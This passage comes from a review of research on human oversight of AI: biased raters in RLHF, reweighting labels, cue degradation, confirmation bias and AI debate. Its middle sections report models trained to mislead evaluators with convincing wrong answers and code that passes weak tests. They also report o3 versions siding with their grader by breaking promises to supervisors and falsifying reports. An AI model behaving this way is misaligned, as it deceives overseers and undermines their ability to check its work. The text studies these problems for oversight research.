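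A low β describes a careless rater reasonably well, but not one whose errors all run in the same direction. Suppose β is 1 and A is better than B by 1.0 points, but B is longer, and its length adds 1.5 points to its appeal. Raters then behave as if B were better by 0.5 points, and choose it about 62% of the time. Because they share this error, hiring more raters only makes the wrong choice look more certain.

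Changing the single β used for everyone doesn't help, because B still comes out ahead. For the reward model to match a 62% share for B, β times B's lead must equal 0.5. That lead is 0.5 points if the developer sets β to 1, and 5 points if the developer sets it to 0.1.

### Giving suspect ratings less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. Their method has four steps:

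1. A language model acting as a judge looks at the question, the two answers and the rater's choice. It estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced that choice.
2. A formula converts D into a weight, β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))). The threshold θ sets where the weight starts to fall sharply, and k sets how steep the fall is.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons, but those with a low β have little influence.
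4. The developers train the final model against this reward model as usual.

In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a choice with a 30% probability of bias had a β of about 0.95, and one with a 50% probability had a β of about 0.05. The judge assesses the rater's choice as well as the question, so a correct answer to the Linda problem keeps nearly full weight. In a smaller experiment, a version that judged only the question did no better than ordinary training.

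The researchers used questions that psychologists and others had designed to trigger known biases. Each had one correct answer and one that fitted the bias. The researchers simulated the raters rather than recruiting people. At first, the simulated raters chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, and the researchers then varied this ratio. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly.

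| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β, and random values, did about as badly as β = 1 at the three-to-one ratio. The adjusted version also kept almost the same score on a general test of truthfulness. With a second base model, the method raised accuracy from 45.8% to 60.0%.

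Changing β in this way can't reverse a wrong label. The formula keeps β between 0 and 1, so a vote for B can lose nearly all of its influence but never becomes a vote for A. The overall ranking can still reverse if enough raters chose correctly. When raters compare the same two answers many times, the reward model puts the right answer ahead only if

(number of right labels × their β) > (number of wrong labels × their β)

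With three wrong labels for each right one, the right labels need more than three times the weight. Weights of 0.95 and 0.05 put the right answer about 2.6 points ahead. But if the judge distinguishes them less clearly, giving the right label a D of 0.38 and the wrong ones 0.42, the weights are about 0.65 and 0.35, and the wrong answer stays ahead. In the length example, where 62% of raters choose B, votes for A would need more than 1.65 times the weight of votes for B. If every rater chose B, there would be no correct votes to give more weight, and the reward model could learn the right ranking only from other questions.

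The method therefore depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Every pair contained one correct and one biased answer, so a judge that recognised a biased choice had also recognised a wrong one. The method raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. For each type of bias, the researchers also used 20 examples with known answers to check whether the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its scores where it was. A further comparison, training on the judge's verdicts alone, would show how much the human labels contribute.

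AI judges have weaknesses too. Wu had 15 language models compare answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always noticed, while the other six accepted the false claim 4% to 33% of the time. When the experimenter reported the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. A judge that handles one comparison at a time, as Horter's does, wouldn't face this pressure, but one that discusses its verdicts with raters might.

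The method is hardest to justify for preferences, where the judge would have to decide which tastes count as biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown people choose less rationally. Gigerenzer's school would reject that defence because it disputes the norms those experiments used.

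### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that no amount of behavioural data is enough by itself to learn what raters value and where they go wrong. A developer therefore can't avoid this dispute just by collecting more data. In the length example, at least three explanations predict exactly the same ratings, so the ratings can't show which one is correct.

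| Explanation | A's true lead | Effect of length | β | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters value accuracy, and length misleads them | +1.0 | −1.5 | 1 | 62% |
| Raters value length and make only random errors | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 62% |
| Raters tend to choose what they value less | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | 62% |

Armstrong and Mindermann state the problem more generally. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill and all of their biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, meaning what the person does in each situation, and looks for a pair that satisfies

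p(R) = π

For every possible reward function, there is some planner that satisfies this equation. In the simplest case, the planner ignores R and always produces π. So even an observer who could predict everything a person would ever do couldn't rule out any account of what that person wants. An AI system that acted on its best guess could, for all it knew, do at least half as badly as the worst possible outcome.

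Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just acts this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
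- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

Some explanations of a person's behaviour are little more than a description of it with a short instruction added. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler. By the same reasoning, a sensible explanation is about as simple as one in which the person wants the opposite and plans to thwart those wants. We therefore can't distinguish someone's values from their opposite by choosing the simplest explanation.

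This part is a proof, although it assumes a programming language in which the basic steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for example, why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also reflect judgments about what is rational, which differ between cultures and even within the same person over time.

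Despite this result, people can often tell values from errors, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Arkes and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion from the example of the dinner guest. Gigerenzer's school uses the point to question psychologists who find irrationality in choices alone, while Armstrong and Mindermann use it to warn engineers who try to infer values from choices.

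### Which assumptions each school would accept

Any correction for raters' errors has to add such an assumption. Neither school has drawn up a list for AI training, so the table lists what each would accept, as inferred from its general position.

| Assumption | Heuristics-and-biases programme | Gigerenzer's school | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in order or wording shouldn't change a choice | Yes | Only if the change carries no information | Repeated pairs, with raters told about their reversals and asked which choice they stand by |
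| The rating serves a goal that someone can measure | Yes, where such a goal exists | Yes, as the main standard | Outcomes, such as whether the user's program ran |
| What raters look at shows what they are trying to judge | Only as partial evidence | Yes, if a definite rule predicts their choices | Records of which parts of an answer raters opened, and in what order |
| An error measured on factual questions also affects preferences | Often | Only where the cues work in the same way | Corrections that researchers estimate on one task and test on another |

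The most direct way to apply the first assumption is to ask raters which of two conflicting choices they stand by. If most raters say a longer answer fooled them, the developer has a reason to treat their preference for length as an error. If they say they wanted the extra detail, it was part of what they valued. But their reply is itself a judgment that depends on how the developer asks, and Wu's participants defended choices they had never made. The developer should therefore ask again later, preferably in different words.

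Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how evidence about a person's thinking can help show what that person wants. A poker player named Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet, either because she wants to win his money or because she wants him to win so that he'll like her. She probably wants the money if she worked out the odds from the cards, but she probably wants to lose if she relied only on Bob's confident manner, concluded that he would win and still called. The steps a rater takes to evaluate an answer could give similar clues. Someone who opens the cited sources before choosing is probably trying to judge accuracy, though an observer still has to assume what each step means to the rater.

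Researchers can use factual questions to measure an error and then subtract it. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers to factual questions and choose the longer one 82% of the time. In the choice model with β at 1, that implies a length effect of about 1.5 points. If the same raters then prefer a longer answer B to a shorter answer A by 62% to 38%, B leads by 0.5 points, and subtracting the length effect puts A ahead by 1.0. Unlike lowering β, this correction can reverse a verdict even when most or all raters chose wrongly. It assumes that length has no value of its own and that the length effect is the same on factual questions as on the questions being corrected.

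The two schools would expect different results from a test of that second assumption. If raters are replacing a hard question with an easier one, as the heuristics-and-biases programme suggests, the length effect should be similar on many topics. If they have learned in which fields longer answers are usually better, the effect should be larger in those fields. A developer could measure it on medical, legal and programming questions with known answers, and use each result to predict ratings in the other two fields. If the effect were 1.5 points in medicine but 0.3 in programming, a single correction would overcorrect in programming or leave much of the error in medicine.

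## When familiar shortcuts fail on model outputs

A cue's reliability may change more between human writing and model outputs than between medicine and programming. People learned what good work looks like mostly from things other people wrote, and the cues they picked up may mean something different, or nothing, when a model wrote the text.

Model outputs can be new to an overseer in three ways. Their content may be unfamiliar, as when someone with no medical training checks advice about surgery and must rely on general cues such as fluency. Their errors may differ from human errors. A reader may take neat notation as a sign that the author was careful throughout, but a language model can write neatly while inventing a result. Finally, training may have shaped the outputs to win raters' approval, which makes cues less useful because raters rely on them.

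Experts and better sources help raters judge unfamiliar content, and practice on graded examples helps them spot strange errors. Optimisation for approval is harder to deal with, because further training can make the next cue raters adopt unreliable.

### How training wears out a cue

Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of answers from a model, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. In 60 pairs, only one answer has a citation, and in 48 of those it is the correct one. The developer then trains the model on ratings from people who favour citations and collects 100 new pairs, in which nearly every answer has a citation.

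| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which exactly one answer has a citation | 60 | 5 |
| Pairs in which that answer is correct | 48 | 2 |
| Cue validity | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Expected correct choices out of 100, with guesses on the other pairs | 68 | 49.5 |

The rater makes fewer correct choices mainly because citations now separate fewer pairs. Even if citations had kept a validity of 0.80 in the last five pairs, the rater would expect only 51.5 correct choices. Five pairs are also too few to show that citations now favor the wrong answer, since a cue with a true validity of 0.80 would do this badly about 6% of the time. But a developer can count the pairs that a cue separates without knowing which answers are correct, so tracking that number for a sharp fall provides an early warning with little effort.

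How much accuracy a rater loses depends on the rule they follow. A rater who uses take-the-best moves on to the next cue when both answers have citations, and loses little if that cue still works. A reviewer who sees one answer at a time and approves anything with a citation will now approve almost everything. Debaters could similarly exploit a judge by steering towards questions the judge tends to get wrong.

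Some cues should stay reliable longer than others. A model can add a citation without checking anything, so citations can easily become common in wrong answers too. Passing a large set of tests that the model has never seen is much harder without a correct program.

### Programs that pass the reviewer's tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's work before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve an algorithmic problem.

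For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from different models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code, so they studied how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

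Thirty-five freelancers then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the code. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model had produced an output.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
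|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-approval rates only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase reflects more convincing errors rather than more errors. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

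In the programming task, passing an evaluator's tests became a less valid cue to correctness after training. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the evaluator's first test. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests, although the model had never seen them. The code also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made it harder to read and pushed evaluators towards these less informative tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

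In the reading task, evaluators could often catch the earlier version of the model because it contradicted itself, for instance by defending one answer at first and the other by the end. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

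Researchers dispute how much this applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut the passages very short. In about 86% to 88% of the reading examples, the model didn't have enough text to work out the answer. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was part of a realistic design, but their paper doesn't mention it.

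Chandna and his co-authors repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting its reward. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators struggled with. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

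The evaluators' mistakes were real, but the experiment probably exaggerates how often normal training produces outputs that cause them. It is better evidence about what happens when a model can't earn its reward by being correct. This may be rare in reading comprehension, where a developer can supply the passage, but it could be common in difficult research, where neither the reward model nor the people who train it can identify the right results.

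### Models that side with their grader

The models in Wen's experiment could have learned particular tricks that happened to score well. Training can also teach a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The grader there is the automated process that scores outputs during training, not a person.

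This habit is hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers. The researchers got around this by changing what the model took to be true. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers according to which the grader rewards some behaviour f and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. They then compared how often each copy showed the behaviour:

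gap = R(grader wants f, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants f, grader doesn't)

R is the share of outputs that show f, and a positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but it worked less well for a model trained to please users.

They then tested versions saved at different stages of a single o3 training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but can finish its task only by breaking the promise.

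| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, while its choices between other parties changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two.

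Changing what raters check is a common defence against cues that have stopped being reliable, but a model like this would weaken it. Suppose the developer in the citation example tells raters to ignore citations and check the arithmetic. A model that had only learned to add citations would need more training to adapt, whereas one that acts on its estimate of what the grader wants could adapt as soon as it learned of the new instructions. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this with human raters, and most of their tasks involved code. But their late o3 version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so good behaviour on a known test may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

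### Why reviewers might miss more errors in AI research

Bowkis and colleagues expect all three kinds of novelty when AI agents do safety research. They argue that reviewers would find errors in this work harder to spot than errors in human research, and the abstract of their paper gives four reasons:

- Training for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- Agents make mistakes that people seldom make. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model under examination.
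- Some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow.
- Agents that share weights, data and training methods may produce more closely related errors than separate human researchers would.

Training for approval can make review much less effective even as the work improves. Suppose a body of research contains 80 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 20 that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers find 74 of the 100 errors and miss 26. If training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, eight of the easy errors and 18 of the hard ones remain. Reviewers now find nine of these 26 errors and miss 17. They miss fewer errors than before, but the share they miss has risen from 26% to 65%. Because they find only nine errors, they may also conclude that little is wrong.

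The number of missed errors may still rise for other reasons. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents can produce far more research than people, which creates more errors in total and pressures reviewers to hurry. Agents may also take on harder problems as they improve.

Related errors are most dangerous when someone combines many results into one verdict. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe but rest on the same theory of how models behave. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if the shared theory has a 10% chance of being false, and its being false would make all ten conclusions wrong, the chance is at least 10%. A reviewer could check every paper carefully and still be badly overconfident about the whole set.

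These are arguments about future research programmes, and the evidence for them is uneven. Wen's experiment gives some support to the worry about approval, subject to the limits that Chandna and his co-authors found. The point about strange mistakes rests mainly on examples, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They also note that other sciences correct many errors through later experiments. Developers can't safely rely on that process to discover that a powerful system is dangerous, so their reviewers would lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

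### When research makes people more confident in wrong answers

Unfamiliar content is easier to study with current models. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 UK freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

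Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimates, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools before giving a final estimate. About half also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The guidance seemed to lower accuracy in the first group of recruits (72% against 74%), but not in the second. Participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question, but would have scored 75% by accepting all of GPT-4's answers without reading them.

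GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, so accepting all its answers gives 36 correct. A participant who scored 74% had about 35.5 correct, so one who caught three of GPT-4's errors must also have rejected three or four of its correct answers. Reviewers may well catch some errors, but they improve the work only if they reject more wrong answers than correct ones.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But people who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. For example, suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and a participant starts with 75% confidence. Finding nothing should raise that confidence to about 80%, and finding a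 contradiction should lower it to about 33%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall to about 66%.

The same logic applies to any search if people start with the right level of trust. The rise in confidence therefore has three possible explanations: participants overrated what they found, they trusted GPT-4 too little beforehand, or the 12 questions were unusually misleading.

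Participants' comments support the view that they overrated their findings. Many became more confident because nothing they read contradicted GPT-4. That was weak evidence, since people without legal or medical training could easily miss a contradiction. Experts later judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. One participant who couldn't settle a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

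The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also reports an earlier experiment that shows how people can catch errors in unfamiliar material. With help from a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, 192 people each answered four questions on similar subjects. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the chatbot, while the chatbot alone would have scored 75%. Half of the people first read arguments that a model had written for both answers. These arguments made no significant difference overall but seemed to help when the chatbot's own answer was wrong. However, the people who read them gave less accurate probabilities.

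In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the chatbot had answered the question incorrectly when asked directly beforehand. In 20 of these, the chatbot gave better information during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Contradictions are a useful cue for people who don't know the subject, but they may not stay useful, because they became rarer in the reading task after Wen and colleagues trained their model.

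### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

An earlier study had given more hope that people and models could do better together. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. One set of questions came from specialised exams, and the other was about long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full.

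| Task | People alone | Model alone, best method | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Stories, five-minute limit | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

The results for each task came from only four people because the researchers left out a fifth person from each group who did better alone than the model.

Bowman and colleagues thought that careful questioning had helped, for instance when people asked about each possible answer separately. But when Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts, they found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge when they had it, and otherwise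 deferred to the model.

The transcripts can't settle the matter, because harder questions probably lead to longer conversations. Even useful questioning could then go along with more wrong answers. But the suggested strategy could produce a gain without any skill at spotting the model's errors. Let k be the share of questions that people know, independently of the model, and m the model's accuracy. Then

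accuracy of the pair = k + (1 − k)m

gain over the model alone = k(1 − m)

If people know 20% of the answers, pairing them with a model that is 75% accurate gives a combined score of 80%, five points above the model alone. With a model that is 95% accurate, the combined score is 96%, a gain of only one point. Even these gains assume that people are always right when they think they know the answer. The last column of the table shows the scores if they are right only 90% of the time.

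| Model alone | Pair, if people are always right when they think they know | Pair, if they are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 92% | 90% |
| 95% | 96% | 94% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 97.2% |

Once the model is more accurate than people's confident answers, the strategy makes the result worse. A person-model pair could then improve its score by ignoring the person, which is a poor basis for oversight.

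The pair's accuracy also doesn't show how few errors the person catches. A person who knows 20% of the answers corrects only 20% of the model's errors, however good the model is. If a developer trains the model on that person's verdicts, it will tend to improve on the questions the person knows and keep its errors on the rest. The model's errors would then no longer be independent of the person's knowledge, and even the small gain in the table could disappear.

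This strategy can't explain the gain on the stories, since participants hadn't read enough to know the answers. Several of them asked the chatbot for a quotation and then searched the story for it. This shortcut takes seconds, and the model can't control what the story contains. But some of the misleading arguments in Wen's experiment used real passages selected to support a wrong answer. A search would confirm that those quotations were genuine, but participants would have to read more of the story to find out what they left out.

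### Confirmation bias or sensible deference

Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias, as the heuristics-and-biases programme would. On this reading, participants saw GPT-4's answer, came to believe it, and gave too much weight to whatever seemed to support it. This fits an earlier study, cited by Bowman and colleagues, in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI showed its answer before people had tried the problem themselves. It also fits the approach of a participant in Bowman and colleagues' own study, who asked for specific facts first to avoid being "primed into believing false answers".

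Gigerenzer's school would start with the options participants had. In the earlier experiment, people working alone did only slightly better than chance. GPT-4's answer was a cue with a validity of 0.75, probably the best available to most participants, so someone using the take-the-best heuristic would follow it. By this account, participants were about as accurate as their situation allowed, and the problem was sources they couldn't interpret and guidance that often didn't help.

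Neither reading explains both the participants' confidence and their accuracy. Confirmation bias explains why confidence rose, but participants who showed it still did nearly as well as they would have by always deferring. Sensible deference explains that accuracy but not the rise in confidence, because someone who simply follows a cue that is right 75% of the time should stay about 75% confident in it.

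An experiment could separate the two by varying when people see the model's answer and how good their sources are. Some participants would see the answer before doing their research, and others only afterwards. Within each group, some would search the open web, while others would get a short set of documents, including one passage chosen by experts that settles the question in plain language.

| Sources | When people see the model's answer | If confirmation bias is the main cause | If people defer for lack of better cues |
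|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Before research | Many wrong answers accepted | Many wrong answers accepted |
| Open web | After research | Clearly fewer | About as many |
| Documents with a decisive passage | Before research | Still a good number | Few |
| Documents with a decisive passage | After research | Few | Few |

The third row is the most informative, because people in that row have a good cue and an early answer to defend. If they still accept many wrong answers, better sources alone won't fix review, and designers should hide the model's answer until the reviewer has looked at the evidence. If they accept few, the money is better spent on finding decisive sources.

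A further test could add a subject on which the model is right only 40% of the time, and show participants the correct answer after each question. People who track how reliable a cue is should soon stop deferring to the model on that subject, while people who defend whatever they see first should keep accepting the model's answers. In every condition, the researchers would need to count the correct answers that people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept, because someone who rejected every answer would score perfectly on the second count alone.

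## What experiments show about human judges of AI debates

Many of the people who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues grew more confident in them because they found nothing against them. In a debate, a second AI system would have argued against each answer in order to win. That could expose mistakes the judge would otherwise miss. But an opponent can also talk a judge out of a correct answer, and both systems can learn which misleading arguments tend to persuade judges.

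### From no effect to large gains

In the first experiments, debate didn't help human judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people limited time with a long story and found that reading an argument for each of two answers didn't help them choose. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added counter-arguments, and judges were right 72% of the time with arguments and 75% without. Results improved when judges couldn't open the story and relied on debaters for quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared debates with consultancies, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. When people did the arguing, judges were right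 in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 did, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had better AI debaters, and their human judges scored 88% after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% unaided. Kenton and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with AI models. They found that debate didn't consistently beat a direct answer from the judge unless the debaters had information the judge lacked, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

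Differences in how judges got their evidence may explain much of the change. In the 2022 counter-argument experiment, both groups of judges saw the excerpts that the writers had picked out, and only the arguments differed. The experiment therefore measured what arguments add for someone who already has the relevant passages, and they added very little. In the later experiments, judges could get passages only through the debaters, so much of debate's benefit may come from the evidence it brings out. A consultant defending a false answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, but in a debate the opponent can quote it. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

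Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline in these comparisons because the consultant had to defend the false answer half the time. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, it might usually defend the correct one.

### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues, whose paper was accepted for the 2026 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, recruited judges who were often mistaken from the start and didn't use the hidden text. Their five experiments had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and very fast computers. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or haven't built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and then answered a narrower question on the same topic. For aircraft, the true answer was that the United States banned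 supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false answer was that it funded research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable.

In the main experiment, participants next read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the narrower question again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single consultant.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
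|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Judges in the debate group started with a score of 41.3%, below the roughly 50% that guessing would have produced, because many of them shared a misconception. The researchers wanted about half of the judges to hold the false general belief, and where too many held either the true or the false belief, they dropped some of those judges at random. They also wrote each false answer to fit the false belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed has good reason to doubt that a government banned them. Before the debate, judges with the false belief were right only 20.0% of the time, while those with the true belief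 were right 61.7% of the time, and the two groups were almost equal in size. Starting with a shared misconception makes this a better test of debate than starting with simple ignorance would.

After the debate, judges who held the false general belief were right 44.4% of the time, and the other judges 70.2%. Neither group's gain was statistically significant on its own. Debate considerably reduced the error that the misinformed judges shared, but most of them still chose the false answer.

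The improvement from debate is probably smaller than the 16 points in the table. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to rise. Its final score, 53 correct out of 92, isn't clearly better than guessing, and the final nine-point gap between the groups could be due to chance. But two of the other experiments included the same debate step before a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other. Across all three experiments, accuracy rose by about ten points, from roughly 48% to 59%. 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, which would be very unlikely if debate did not tend to favour the truth.

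Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with the matching general statement, which may have made lying harder than it would be in practice. For example, a debater with the false answer about American policy had to deny that anyone had built a working supersonic airliner, and its opponent could refute this by mentioning Concorde. A debater free to choose its own lie would probably pick one that is harder to disprove.

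The researchers also tested whether a debate changed judges' general beliefs or only their answer to the question debated. They gave 89 people a debate on one question and then asked them a different question on the same topic. The judges answered the second question correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. This score is close to that of the main experiment but wasn't significantly better than guessing.

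### What voting and discussion add

To study voting, Carro and colleagues used their existing data to form 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest final accuracy in any of their human experiments.

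These 19-point gains measure how much the debate changed the groups' verdicts, not how much voting added. Individual judges in the three experiments that supplied the votes were correct about 59% of the time after the debate. Majority voting therefore added roughly four points. Weighting votes by confidence added nearly three more, which is a difference of two groups out of 72.

As expected, voting didn't help when most judges shared the mistake. After the debate, a simple majority vote was right 41.7% of the time in groups where most members held the false general belief, and 83.3% of the time in groups where most held the true one.

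Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, groups of two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed the question with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, though the gain could be due to chance. In both experiments, people became about five points more confident.

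By contrast, people did far better on the Linda problem when they could consult one another, probably because someone who notices the conjunction rule can demonstrate it to the rest of the group. Carro and colleagues did not let participants look anything up, so a judge who was right about supersonic flights could not prove it.

### Judges with strong views

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as their topic because many people have strong views on it. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judges could ask questions between rounds.

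| Judges' general view | Correct before → after debate | Correct before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges reported in the abstract is the final gap between debate and consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy lowering their accuracy.

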